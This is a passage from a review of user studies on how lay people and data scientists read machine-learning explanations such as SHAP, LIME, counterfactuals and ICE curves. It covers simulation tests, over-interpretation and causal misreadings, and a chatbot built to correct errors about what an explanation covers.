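Xuan and colleagues report this difference as a *t* statistic of 4.02 (ignoring its sign), which the following formula converts into standard deviations:

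$$d=t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

If about 40 of the 200 participants answered correctly, *d* is roughly 0.7, which is a fairly large difference. The difference for model structure was smaller but in the same direction, and the differences for decision surfaces and counterfactuals were not significant.

Feature importance was also the only type for which confidence was not significantly lower on the unspecified question than on the explicated one. Across all four types, average confidence was 72 on explicated questions and 67 on unspecified ones.

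The answer options may explain part of this. A participant who feels lost can choose "cannot infer" and then report low confidence, without having noticed any limit in the chart. But that should have produced a similar gap for all four explanations, and the gap was clear for only two. Whatever the cause, the most confident readers of an importance chart were more likely to have over-interpreted it.

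### Do easier explanations mislead more?

Xuan and colleagues conclude that comprehension is a "double-edged sword", because the explanations people understood best were also the most misleading. People rated decision surfaces and feature importance the easiest to understand, and with these explanations they scored highest on explicated information but lowest on unspecified information.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on counterfactuals, the only type whose unspecified score was clearly higher than the others. Decision surfaces were the easiest explanation by both measures, but feature importance had the lowest unspecified score. Neither scored significantly below model structure, which was the hardest.

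Each explanation also had only one question of each kind, worded differently for the two models. For the tree, the unspecified question about feature importance was about the direction of an effect, while those about the other explanations were about which features mattered most. A low score on the feature importance question could mean that importance charts mislead people, or that questions about direction do. Asking more questions might have shown which was true, but adding participants would not have.

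One comparison avoids the problem, because the decision surface and the counterfactual had the same unspecified assertion in the decision-tree version. The odds of answering "cannot infer" were about 2.3 times as high with the counterfactual, which was the harder of the two to understand. This supports the researchers' claim, but there is another possible explanation. Nearly half of the participants got the explicated question about the counterfactual wrong, and people may choose "cannot infer" simply because they are confused. The researchers checked whether participants with low confidence used that answer more often, and the difference was small (1.95 times against the average of 1.875). However, that check compared participants with one another, so it can't show whether a confusing explanation leads everyone to choose "cannot infer" more often.

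Participants' scores on explicated and unspecified questions were not significantly related (*p* = 0.10). If understanding what an explanation shows made people overlook its limits, the relationship should have been negative. More educated participants did slightly better on unspecified questions, scoring about 0.17 points higher out of four for each additional level of education. They also tended to do better on explicated questions.

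The evidence still supports a weaker version of the claim, that reading an explanation well gives little protection against over-interpreting it. Participants shown decision surfaces would have scored 85% on a quiz with only answerable questions, but about three quarters of them drew a conclusion that the surface didn't support.

### From the model to the world

"Raising glucose raises the risk" can be a statement about the model's output or about the patient's body.

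*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) argues that feature-based explanations invite the confusion because they have the form of causal statements. In one of its examples, a feature labelled "56+" causes an algorithm to rate someone as high-risk. That can be an accurate description of the algorithm, but readers can easily conclude that the feature also causes the outcome itself. The paper also describes an error in the other direction. If a model includes several features that depend on a protected attribute, such as sex, the explanation may assign some of that attribute's importance to them and rank the attribute lower. A short bar for sex is therefore poor evidence that sex makes little difference.

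People make similar inferences from ordinary charts. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which participants read causation into correlations with every type of chart tested, though more with lines and dots than with bars. In *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024), people judged pairs of concepts both with and without a chart. Their existing opinions about what caused what affected how they read the charts and how confident they were in that reading. Someone who sees "glucose" on the top bar of an explanation plot is therefore likely to interpret it partly through what they already believe about glucose.

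People seem to make the same mistake with explanation plots. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-experts, some participants assumed that the bars in a feature attribution chart showed causal effects, and participants tended to choose the most important features as the ones to act on. The study used interviews, so it shows that the error occurs but not how common it is.

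Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested the causal step with sentences instead of plots. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, expensive haircuts and an office plant. Another group also learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group got the prediction and a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

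Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected people with each attribute to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to earn more. Compared with the prediction alone, the counterfactuals raised the recommendation ratings but did not significantly change the expectation ratings. So people became more willing to recommend an office plant as a way to earn a high salary, without seeing it as a better sign of one. The recommendation ratings did not change significantly for education and employment sector, which people already considered causes of higher pay.

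The effect was small, with group membership accounting for about 3% of the variation in recommendations. That percentage fits the reported test statistic if the analysis treated all 837 ratings, nine from each person, as independent. Ratings from one person are usually related, so the result is probably less certain than the *p*-values suggest. Recommendations are also an imperfect measure of causal belief, since someone might recommend an office plant just because it is cheap to try. Still, the counterfactuals raised recommendations again in a second experiment with 271 people.

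In the second experiment, half of the participants also saw a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that a factor correlated with higher pay does not necessarily cause it. Among people who saw counterfactuals, the note lowered recommendations to about the same level as among people who saw only the prediction. The note was hard to miss because it appeared on its own page and again before the questions, and participants may also have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data* (2019) describes a related difficulty. Some participants wrote stock phrases such as "correlation is not causation", and the researchers could not tell whether these participants had read a causal relation into the data anyway.

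Papers that use SHAP sometimes include such a warning. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a clinical paper on predicting live births after fertility treatment, cautions that a high SHAP importance for embryo quality or the woman's age is not evidence that modifying it would change the chance of a birth. The experiment with Tom's salary gives some reason to put the warning next to the plot, where readers will see it just before they draw a conclusion.

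### Correcting the reading in conversation

A general note about correlation wouldn't stop someone from misjudging the model itself. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) built a chatbot to correct specific errors about what an explanation covers, described in *Explanation Navigator*. They first interviewed nine people without formal training in machine learning. The interviews used a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit, and each participant studied a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves for one applicant.

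Four of the nine took the sign and size of a SHAP bar as showing what would happen if the feature changed. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and the applicant should raise them. A linear model shows why this fails. If its features are unrelated to one another, the SHAP value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ is the applicant's value and $\bar{x}_i$ is the average value. Suppose the applicant pays on time 60% of the time, the average is 80%, and each percentage point adds 0.6 to the score. The bar for on-time payment is −12. Suppose the same applicant has used 90% of their available credit, the average is 50%, and each point subtracts 0.3. That bar is also −12. Raising the first feature would increase the score and raising the second would lower it, but the two bars look identical.

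All nine participants also tried to rank features by the slope or shape of their ICE curves. In a linear model, the slope is $w_i$, but an applicant with exactly the average value for a feature has a SHAP value of zero for it, however steep the curve is.

The researchers then showed participants all three explanations together. These contained the information needed for every question, but people tended to use the explanation they liked best throughout. When another explanation happened to agree, they took this as confirmation. An early version of the chatbot, which answered each question by bringing up a suitable explanation, didn't reliably help either. One participant was confused to see a global ranking that differed from the local one. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi concluded that people also need to hear why their original inference was wrong.

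The finished chatbot, Explanation Navigator, identifies what the user wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen answers the question. If it doesn't, the chatbot says why and then shows one that does. It uses a large language model, GPT-5.1, to interpret questions and write replies, but ordinary explanation software computes the values and draws the charts.

An online experiment compared three groups, with 316 people in total, most of whom reported limited knowledge of AI. The first group saw the explanation with only a short description. The second, called the scope disclosure group, used a restricted chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation but offered no alternative. The third used the full Navigator. About half of each group worked with SHAP bars and the rest with ICE curves, which made six subgroups of 51 to 54 people.

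After practising on two sample applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. Four could be answered from the plot. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Condition | Unanswerable questions correct, SHAP bars | Unanswerable questions correct, ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Scope disclosure | 49.7% | 34.3% |
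| Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The Navigator raised the score by 37 percentage points for SHAP bars and 44 for ICE curves compared with the explanation alone. That is about two more correct answers out of six with the bars and nearly three more with the curves. Compared with scope disclosure, it raised the score by 16 points for the bars and 26 for the curves. All of these differences were statistically significant.

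The Navigator group also did about 13 points better than the group without a chatbot on the answerable questions, for both types of plot. It would have done worse on these if people had just ticked "cannot tell" more often on everything. With SHAP bars, the Navigator group scored 80.4% and the group without a chatbot 67.6%. The scope disclosure group scored almost as high, at 79.2%, so the alternative explanations seem to have helped mainly with the unanswerable questions.

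Even after using the Navigator, participants got about 34% of the unanswerable questions wrong with SHAP bars and 39% wrong with ICE curves. They also got about a fifth of the answerable questions about the bars wrong. The unanswerable questions about the bars asked what would happen if a feature rose, what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50, and whether a feature was the most important one for all applicants. Those about the curves asked which features had affected the current score most, whether a feature had contributed positively or negatively to it, and whether a trend would hold for other applicants.

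The comparison with the explanation-only group probably overstates the chatbot's benefit. Chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant and were instructed to find out what the explanation could and could not provide. One suggested question was whether improving an applicant's on-time payment rate would increase the score, which closely resembles a test question. The explanation-only group had no such practice and finished in about 10 minutes, against 16 for the others. But that group did know from the introduction that the test was about whether the chart gave enough information, and it still missed most of the unanswerable questions.

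The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, because people used them for similar lengths of time and asked a similar number of questions. It shows that the alternative explanation adds something once people know why the first one is insufficient. It is less clear whether it would work without that correction, because no group received only alternative explanations. The evidence on that point comes from the nine interviews. Participants also took the test immediately after using the chatbot, so the results don't show whether they would remember the limits of a SHAP plot a week later.

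## Predicting the model from its explanations

A lender who has studied explanations of twenty loan decisions may want to know what the model will do with the next applicant. Researchers test whether people can make such predictions in two ways. In forward simulation, a participant sees a new input, such as an applicant's details, and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts what the model would output if part of the input changed. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed both tests in 2017, although in their counterfactual version participants had to find a change that would alter the output.

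### Correct bars, wrong prediction

Someone can read every bar correctly and still fail both tests. In the interaction model from the house example, age lowers the price of small houses but not of large ones. If all four kinds of house are equally common, the base value is 200 and SHAP gives these results for three of them:

| House | Size | Age | Predicted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, new | +25 | +5 | 230 |
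| Large, old | +35 | −5 | 230 |
| Small, new | −25 | +15 | 190 |

The model predicts a price of 150 for a small, old house. The obvious way for a reader to predict this price is to add the bar for "small" from the last row and the bar for "old" from the row above it to the starting value, but this gives 200 − 25 − 5 = 170. The counterfactual question of what would happen if the small, new house were old leads to the same mistake, because replacing +15 with −5 also gives 170.

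The small, old house has bars of −35 and −15, and neither number is in the table. A SHAP value describes a feature in one case, and it carries over to other cases only if the model adds up separate effects. The bar for a large size is +25 in one row and +35 in the next, which suggests that this model doesn't work that way, but readers can't tell from that difference what to predict instead.

Counterfactual questions can be hard even for people who have the model's approximate weights. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people simulate models that classified wines or mushrooms, using a table of weights, a decision tree or both. Participants did worse when they had to change a feature to reverse the output than when they had to predict the output. To reverse the output using weights, people have to work backwards from the total score. One participant in the preparatory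 interviews saw that the score had to fall by 290 and divided this by the weight for height, 90, to get a reduction of a little over 3. A SHAP plot doesn't show the weight needed for this calculation. However, the gap in accuracy probably exaggerates the difference in understanding, because guessing gives a 50% chance of success on a two-way prediction and no such help with choosing a feature and an amount.

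### A controlled test

An explanation of the test case can reveal the model's prediction, as a SHAP waterfall does. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations* (2022), a learning algorithm that received each test case with its LIME explanation predicted the model's output correctly every time after training on 100 examples. Without the explanations, it was correct 86% of the time.

People take the same shortcut. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) asked 335 people to predict how a model would classify wines, incomes or types of forest. Some participants saw bars showing how features contributed towards one class or the other. Judging by the strategies inferred from their answers, everyone who wasn't answering at random added up the bars while they were visible. Once the bars were gone, only 32% to 65% of participants, depending on the dataset, still tried to work out the contributions. The others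 relied on a few features that seemed to matter. In general, people who had practised with explanations still did better than those who had never seen any, so they had learned something they could use without the chart. But the study had already excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension check, a third of those who took it.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had earlier designed a test to prevent this and other problems. In their forward test, they explained different cases from the ones they tested, measured accuracy before and after participants saw explanations, and required an answer for every case. They chose test cases that the model got wrong about half the time, so participants couldn't succeed just by guessing the true answer.

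The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them returned to test a second method on different data, and the group made 2,166 predictions in all. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another classified people by whether they earned over $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the original 16 again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions for the new cases. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's outputs for altered versions of cases, first without explanations of the original cases and then with them.

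Besides LIME and Anchors, Hase and Bansal tested three methods of their own. The first showed a similar known case (a prototype), the second showed a series of changes that would reverse the output, and the third combined all the other methods. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, for the two kinds of test together.

| Explanation | Income data | Film reviews |
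|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
| Anchors | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| Prototype | +1.7 ± 10.1 | +3.7 ± 9.7 |
| Series of changes | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 |
| Combination | +0.3 ± 10.3 | +3.8 ± 11.1 |

Before seeing explanations, participants averaged 71% on the income data and 63% on the reviews. Only LIME on the income data produced a statistically significant improvement (*p* = 0.014). If the ten comparisons were independent and no explanation helped, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least one result that strong. The intervals are too wide to rule out useful gains from most of the other methods. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test instead, prototypes significantly improved counterfactual simulation, by 9.5 points, but LIME's gains of between 5 and 6 points on each test were not significant.

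No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice could account for some of the improvement. It probably didn't account for much, since several methods brought almost no change under the same procedure.

One film review shows how reading an explanation correctly can mislead. The original sentence called a film bittersweet and rich with human events, and the model classified it as positive. LIME gave five words weights below 0.04 each, on top of a starting value of 0.91. The altered sentence replaced three of those five words. Anyone who read the weights properly would have expected little change, but the classification changed to negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after participants had seen explanations, and no method improved on their earlier accuracy.

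Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. These ratings did not predict who would get the counterfactual questions right. On the income data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. The combined explanations were among the highest rated but had no clear benefit.

Researchers now also use the counterfactual test on language models' explanations of their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows Hase and Bansal's set-up and scores an explanation by how much it improves people's predictions of the model's answer to a follow-up question.

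### From single loans to the whole model

Hase and Bansal's participants had some technical training. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people who mostly had no practical knowledge of AI could understand a whole model from local SHAP explanations. Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers with university degrees did a similar study online by themselves.

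The participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending website. A model of 100 decision trees used seven features, such as credit history and number of dependents, to predict the risk that a borrower would miss a payment. The SHAP explanations were shown in a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, one per row. Red cells marked feature values that raised the predicted risk from the base value of 32%, blue cells marked those that lowered it, and stronger colours meant larger SHAP values. Participants could sort the table, load other requests, or invent a borrower and see the prediction.

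After exploring the table, participants wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked. They then answered eight prediction questions. Six asked which of five ranges (such as 0–20%) the model's prediction would fall in, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Finally, they saw the correct answers. At each stage they rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

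| Stage | Moderated study | Online study |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online participants feel that they understood the model better. On the test, however, they averaged 2.66 correct answers out of eight and the moderated group averaged 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, 67% of the online participants lowered their rating of their own understanding, and the group's average rating fell below its level from before the explanations.

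Chromik and colleagues interpret this as an illusion of explanatory depth. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced the term in 2002 for people's tendency to overrate how well they understand complex things until they have to explain them. Later studies found it with bicycles, where people who can name the parts easily assume they know how the parts work together. It is also hard to say what a complete explanation would include, and most people rarely have to give one, so they seldom discover the gaps in their understanding. A table of SHAP values could encourage the same mistake, because it names every feature and gives it a number but doesn't show separately how interactions between features contribute to those numbers.

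In the original experiments, simply explaining something lowered people's ratings. The same happened in the moderated study, where 48% of participants lowered their rating after writing their explanation, but ratings did not drop significantly online. The moderated participants had spent much longer exploring the table (9.8 minutes against 3.8) and writing (10.9 against 6.7). Answering the prediction questions did not lower ratings significantly in either group, so people could apparently get most of the questions wrong without noticing.

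Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked. They scanned the columns for rules that always held and paid most attention to exceptions. One decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, then loaded more requests and found a borrower who didn't fit. All six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. They made up short rules to help them remember, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and overlooked other contributing features, such as gender. Some expected each additional dependent to push the risk in the same direction and called the model illogical when it didn't.

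The drop in ratings may be only partly due to an illusion. The researchers had told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features. Someone can know that credit history matters most and still be unable to place a prediction within a range of 20 percentage points. A participant who gave a 4 and then scored three out of eight may therefore have rated their understanding accurately, but would still have had good reason to lower the rating after seeing the score. *Better Together?* (2024) reports a similar problem with self-ratings. Its participants judged their understanding relative to the information they had at the time, so many gave the same rating after an explanation even though they said they understood more.

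The study also cannot show whether the SHAP values helped people predict, because everyone who took the test had seen them. Participants got about one more question right than they would have by guessing, and they could have done that just by assuming that borrowers with bad credit records are risky.

### Cases the model gets wrong

In the second part of their study, Jalali and colleagues gave the same participants a harder task. Each participant studied LIME or SHAP plots for three apartments that the model had correctly classified, one each as low-price, medium-price and high-price. They then predicted the model's output for two new apartments. The model had misclassified a medium-price apartment as low-price and a high-price one as medium-price, so participants who answered with the true class got the model's output wrong.

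Participants using SHAP gave 15 right answers out of 44 (34%), and those using LIME gave 20 out of 48 (42%). Guessing at random among the three classes would get 33% right. Many of the SHAP users identified the apartment's true class but failed to predict the model's, which was the mistake the task was designed to reveal. About three quarters of all participants said the plots did not contain enough information for them to judge a new apartment.

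The researchers then showed participants plots of other apartments close to the boundary between two classes, including misclassified apartments and counterfactual examples. Participants answered the same questions about the same two apartments again, and 52% of the SHAP answers and 65% of the LIME answers were right. The improvement was clear for LIME but borderline for SHAP, with a *p*-value of 0.055 or 0.030 depending on the analysis.

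Examples near the boundary could well be more useful than typical ones, since they show where the output changes. In the house example, the small, old house reveals the interaction. But Jalali and colleagues had no group that tried again with more ordinary examples. Participants had also just seen the model make mistakes, which would have been a good reason to change their answers even if they had learned nothing from the new bars.

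### Knowing the subject instead of the model

The main difficulty with simulation tests is that people may predict the model correctly because they know the subject. A good model is usually right, so anyone who knows the right answer can usually predict the model. Hase and Bansal's income model was correct for 83% of people, so on an ordinary sample, a participant who knew everyone's true income would match it 83% of the time without knowing anything about the model. On the balanced sample in the forward test, the same participant would match it only half the time.

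One solution is to use anonymous feature names, as Jalali and colleagues did. Another is to use material that nobody has opinions about. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw a heatmap laid over a line chart and predicted whether the model would answer "Class A" or "Class B". However, people who use explanation plots at work may need their knowledge of the features to notice a faulty model.

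In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) kept the familiar features and measured three things separately. In this preliminary experiment from May 2026, 42 people who had worked in decision-making roles predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time of day and similar features. They were given a generalized additive model's predictions and a plot of each feature's contribution. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds.

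One group could ask a chatbot about the model and its explanations, and the other had a fixed set of written questions and answers. Everyone practised on 16 cases with feedback, then made predictions for new cases without feedback or assistance. Eight further questions tested model understanding (what the model does in particular ranges of a feature), and another eight tested error identification (where the model goes badly wrong).

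| Measure | Chatbot | Written guidance | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | The model's error: 120.6 |
| Model understanding | 50% | 47% | Guessing: 20% |
| Error identification | 34% | 31% | Guessing: 17% |

Both groups predicted rentals better than the model did, but they got only about half of the questions about the model right and a third of those about its errors. The first measure compares participants' predictions with the true number of rentals, so it doesn't test whether they could simulate the model. To do well, they had to depart from the model where it was wrong, and everyday knowledge, such as that few people cycle in strong wind, would help them do so. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants had learned how the model worked, relied on intuition about bicycles or picked up rules that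 happened to work.

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The researchers say they wouldn't expect a much larger sample to change this, but the data are less conclusive than that suggests. Based on the reported test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in prediction error runs from about 10 rentals in the chatbot's favour to about 15 against it. Participants beat the model by only 21 rentals on average, so an advantage of 10 would matter. The written guidance covered the same topics as the chatbot, which made an advantage harder to show, and participants made only modest use of either. The Explanation Navigator, which was more successful, corrected one specific kind of error and was tested on that error.

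An explanation of one model can mislead people about another, much as knowledge of the subject can. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, taught people the weights of one model, such as one for diabetes risk, and then asked them to predict the output of a related model, such as one for heart disease. In the preparatory interviews, participants who got no explanation of the second model tended to reuse the weights of the first.

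The researchers detected this in their main experiments by checking which model's explanation a participant's estimate was closer to. Suppose a participant is asked about the heart disease model, whose weights give a patient a score of 60, while the diabetes weights give 40. An estimate of 55 is three times as close to the right explanation as to the wrong one, but an ordinary accuracy score would record only an error of 5. Wang and colleagues also asked participants to recall the weights and say how they differed between the two models, which helps separate people who have forgotten an explanation from those who remember it but can't apply it.

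In the first experiment, with 400 people, those who saw how each weight changed from one model to the other generally made the most accurate estimates and best understood how the weights differed. Results were more mixed in a second experiment, in which 222 people compared two models that used partly different features. Both experiments used the output of the simplified linear explanation as the correct answer, and that could differ from the model's own output. The scores therefore measure how well people learned the explanation, and someone who learned it perfectly could still mispredict the model wherever the two differ.

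## How data scientists read the plots

Data scientists use explanation plots to check models before anyone relies on them. To do this, they must read the plot correctly and notice when something in it looks wrong. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues studied both abilities, first by watching 11 data scientists work through a task and then by surveying 197.

### A spike at age 38

The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built six of these problems into a task, in which models used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each of the 11 participants got a notebook (a document that combines code, charts and text), a short tutorial and one of two tools. Six used a generalized additive model with its own plots, and five used SHAP plots of a model built from decision trees.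 The two models were about equally accurate.

One of the problems was missing data. When some people's ages are missing, a common quick fix is to fill in the average. Kaur and colleagues imitated a bad case of this by changing the age to 38, the average, for 10% of the people who earned over $50,000. They didn't change the low earners' ages.

Suppose a dataset of 1,000 people has 250 high earners, and 30 of the people really are 38, including 10 of the high earners. The change sets the recorded age of about 25 more high earners to 38. The share of high earners at that age goes from 10 in 30 (33%) to 35 in 55 (64%). A model fitted to these data predicts a much higher chance of a high income for people who are 38, and the plot for age has a sharp spike there. The plot correctly describes a model that is wrong about people who really are 38.

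When the researchers asked how age was related to income, 4 of the 11 participants questioned the spike at age 38. One of the others said that 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another ran a statistical test, found that the result agreed with SHAP about age, concluded "All's good!" and gave the highest possible confidence rating. But the test used the same altered ages as the model, so its agreement with the plot did not show that the ages were real.

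| Problem | What the researchers did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed some high earners' ages to 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, under two names | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 of 11 |
| Changes over time | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
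| Too few cases for debugging | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average (the counts in the table come to slightly more). This figure overstates how well they read the plots, because the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants could also doubt that a model from 1994 still works without looking at a plot, and on the last problem they got credit for recognising that 20 cases were too few. The other four problems, which were faults in the data, account for only 11 of the 29 successes, or one per participant. Yet participants' average confidence that they understood the plots was 5.6 out of 7.

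The researchers describe most participants' behaviour as misuse, meaning they relied on the tools too heavily. Some trusted the plots because the software was popular. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another, who admitted not fully understanding SHAP values, assumed there was a good reason for showing them. Two participants largely gave up on the tool, which the researchers call disuse. One of them had noticed that the plots had different axis ranges and asked whether reading a force plot required "some sort of calipers". Many of the others overlooked the axis ranges and misjudged how much each feature contributed.

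In *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) ran a similar study with 10 data scientists at the Dutch bank ING, using credit data. This time, "average months in file" was filled in with the average value, 78, for some good borrowers, and 9 of the 10 participants noticed the spike. They were also less confident that they understood the plots (4.91 out of 7) and rated the model's readiness to deploy at only 2.85 out of 7.

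The unfamiliar features may have helped prevent misuse. Most people can think of a reason someone might earn well at 38, but few have a ready explanation for 78 months in a credit file. Baghele suspected that features easier to understand would have led to more misuse. However, noticing the spike did not always make participants doubt the explanation. One participant called it "interesting", asked why it happened and then gave the top rating for both understanding the explanation and finding it reasonable. Only one person noticed the duplicate categories, as in the earlier study. Baghele scored generously, counting a stated wish to investigate as a good answer, and did not measure how accurately participants read the plots.

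### Reading a chart without knowing what it measures

Kaur and colleagues measured accuracy in their survey. They recruited people with some experience of machine learning through company mailing lists and social media, and used the same data and models as before. Respondents could not explore the data themselves, but they saw the output of commands that earlier participants had commonly run.

Four multiple-choice questions tested whether respondents could read the plots, for example by asking for the third most important feature. People who saw the additive model's plots were significantly more accurate than those who saw SHAP plots. They were also more confident that they understood the plots and found the task less demanding. Kaur and colleagues conclude that explanations based on additive models are easier to understand. But the two tools also draw their charts differently, which may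 explain part of the gap. SHAP showed individual predictions as force plots, the design that did worst on basic questions in the later house-price experiments.

The survey also asked respondents to describe in their own words what the axes showed. One axis in every plot represented a score, such as the SHAP value, and very few respondents could explain it.

| Description of the score axis | Plot of one prediction | Plot of one feature | Plot of the whole model |
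|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Many participants in the last row thought that the scores were the model's predictions or the true outcomes in the data. Someone making this mistake might read a SHAP value of 0.5 as a 50% chance of a high income, when it means that the feature adds 0.5 to the log-odds. They could still identify the third-longest bar, so a ranking question would not reveal the mistake.

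The table probably makes understanding look somewhat worse than it was. The survey took about 44 minutes, and some people who copied the axis title, "Shap value", may have been tired rather than ignorant. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to separate general understanding of the plots from deeper understanding of the scores. Even if everyone who copied the axis title knew what it meant, about half of the descriptions would show no understanding. The percentages must also leave out some respondents, since no whole number of people out of 197 comes to 1.9%.

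### Charts with the wrong names

For 97 of the 197 respondents, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the plots of single predictions and of the whole model, without changing the models. The features that mattered least now appeared to matter most, and vice versa.

The rearrangement made no significant difference to accuracy on the four reading questions. This is expected, because the questions tested whether people could read what the plot showed. Someone who gives the name shown on the third bar has read the plot correctly, even if that name is wrong.

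People who saw the altered plots were significantly less confident that the underlying model was reasonable. This happened with both tools, and among people who saw altered plots, those using the additive model were more sceptical than those using SHAP. Kaur and colleagues find this reassuring, since it means that the mere presence of a chart was not enough to convince people. But respondents were about as confident as before that the *explanation* was reasonable, even though the researchers had altered only the plots and not the model. It was natural for them to doubt the model instead, as they had no particular reason to suspect that the software had mislabelled its own bars.

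Their doubts also had little effect on what they said they would do. Few respondents mentioned any suspicion in their written answers, and those who saw altered plots rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all the groups, 18.3% gave a low rating, 14.2% gave a neutral one, and about two thirds thought the model was more ready than not. Some relied on the accuracy figures and their own experience. Others made up stories to fit the plot. One person who saw an altered plot listed the features that pointed to a high income, including being married and white, and said this "makes actual sense". Another, who saw a normal plot, explained that widowed people earn more because they are more likely to inherit.

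The 2020 study had no group without plots, so it could not show whether the plots made people less critical or whether people would have missed the faults anyway. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison in a controlled experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. Those with access to explanation tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited time and attention and so tend to settle for an answer that seems good enough. On this account, the tools do harm partly because people who have them stop looking sooner.

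### Whether experience helps

In the 2020 survey, people read the plots more accurately if they had used machine learning for longer or if it was a larger part of their daily work. Background factors together explained about 27% of the variation in accuracy. In the later house-price experiments, by contrast, people who reported more knowledge of AI scored slightly lower. Confidence predicted accuracy better in the survey than in most of the studies of lay people. The correlation was 0.49, so confidence accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

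More experienced data scientists were only slightly less confident in a doubtful model. Experience had a correlation of −0.27 with confidence that the model was reasonable and −0.17 with confidence that the explanation was reasonable, or about 7% and 3% of the variation. One respondent with only two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no problems in an altered plot. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance, so the results are tentative.

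*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) directly compared 12 experts with 11 novices. Each participant explored data on *Titanic* passengers and a model that predicted who survived. They had a SHAP tutorial, several kinds of SHAP plot, and a table of similar passengers for whom the model made a different prediction. They could also write their own code. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer.

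| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74.2% | 80.9% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.95 |
| Share of the session spent on the tutorial | 8.7% | 12.1% |
| Share of the session spent on SHAP plots | 32.1% | 31.6% |

The novices outscored the experts by two thirds of a question, which could easily be due to chance with such small groups. It is safer to conclude that the experts showed no advantage, although they were just as confident.

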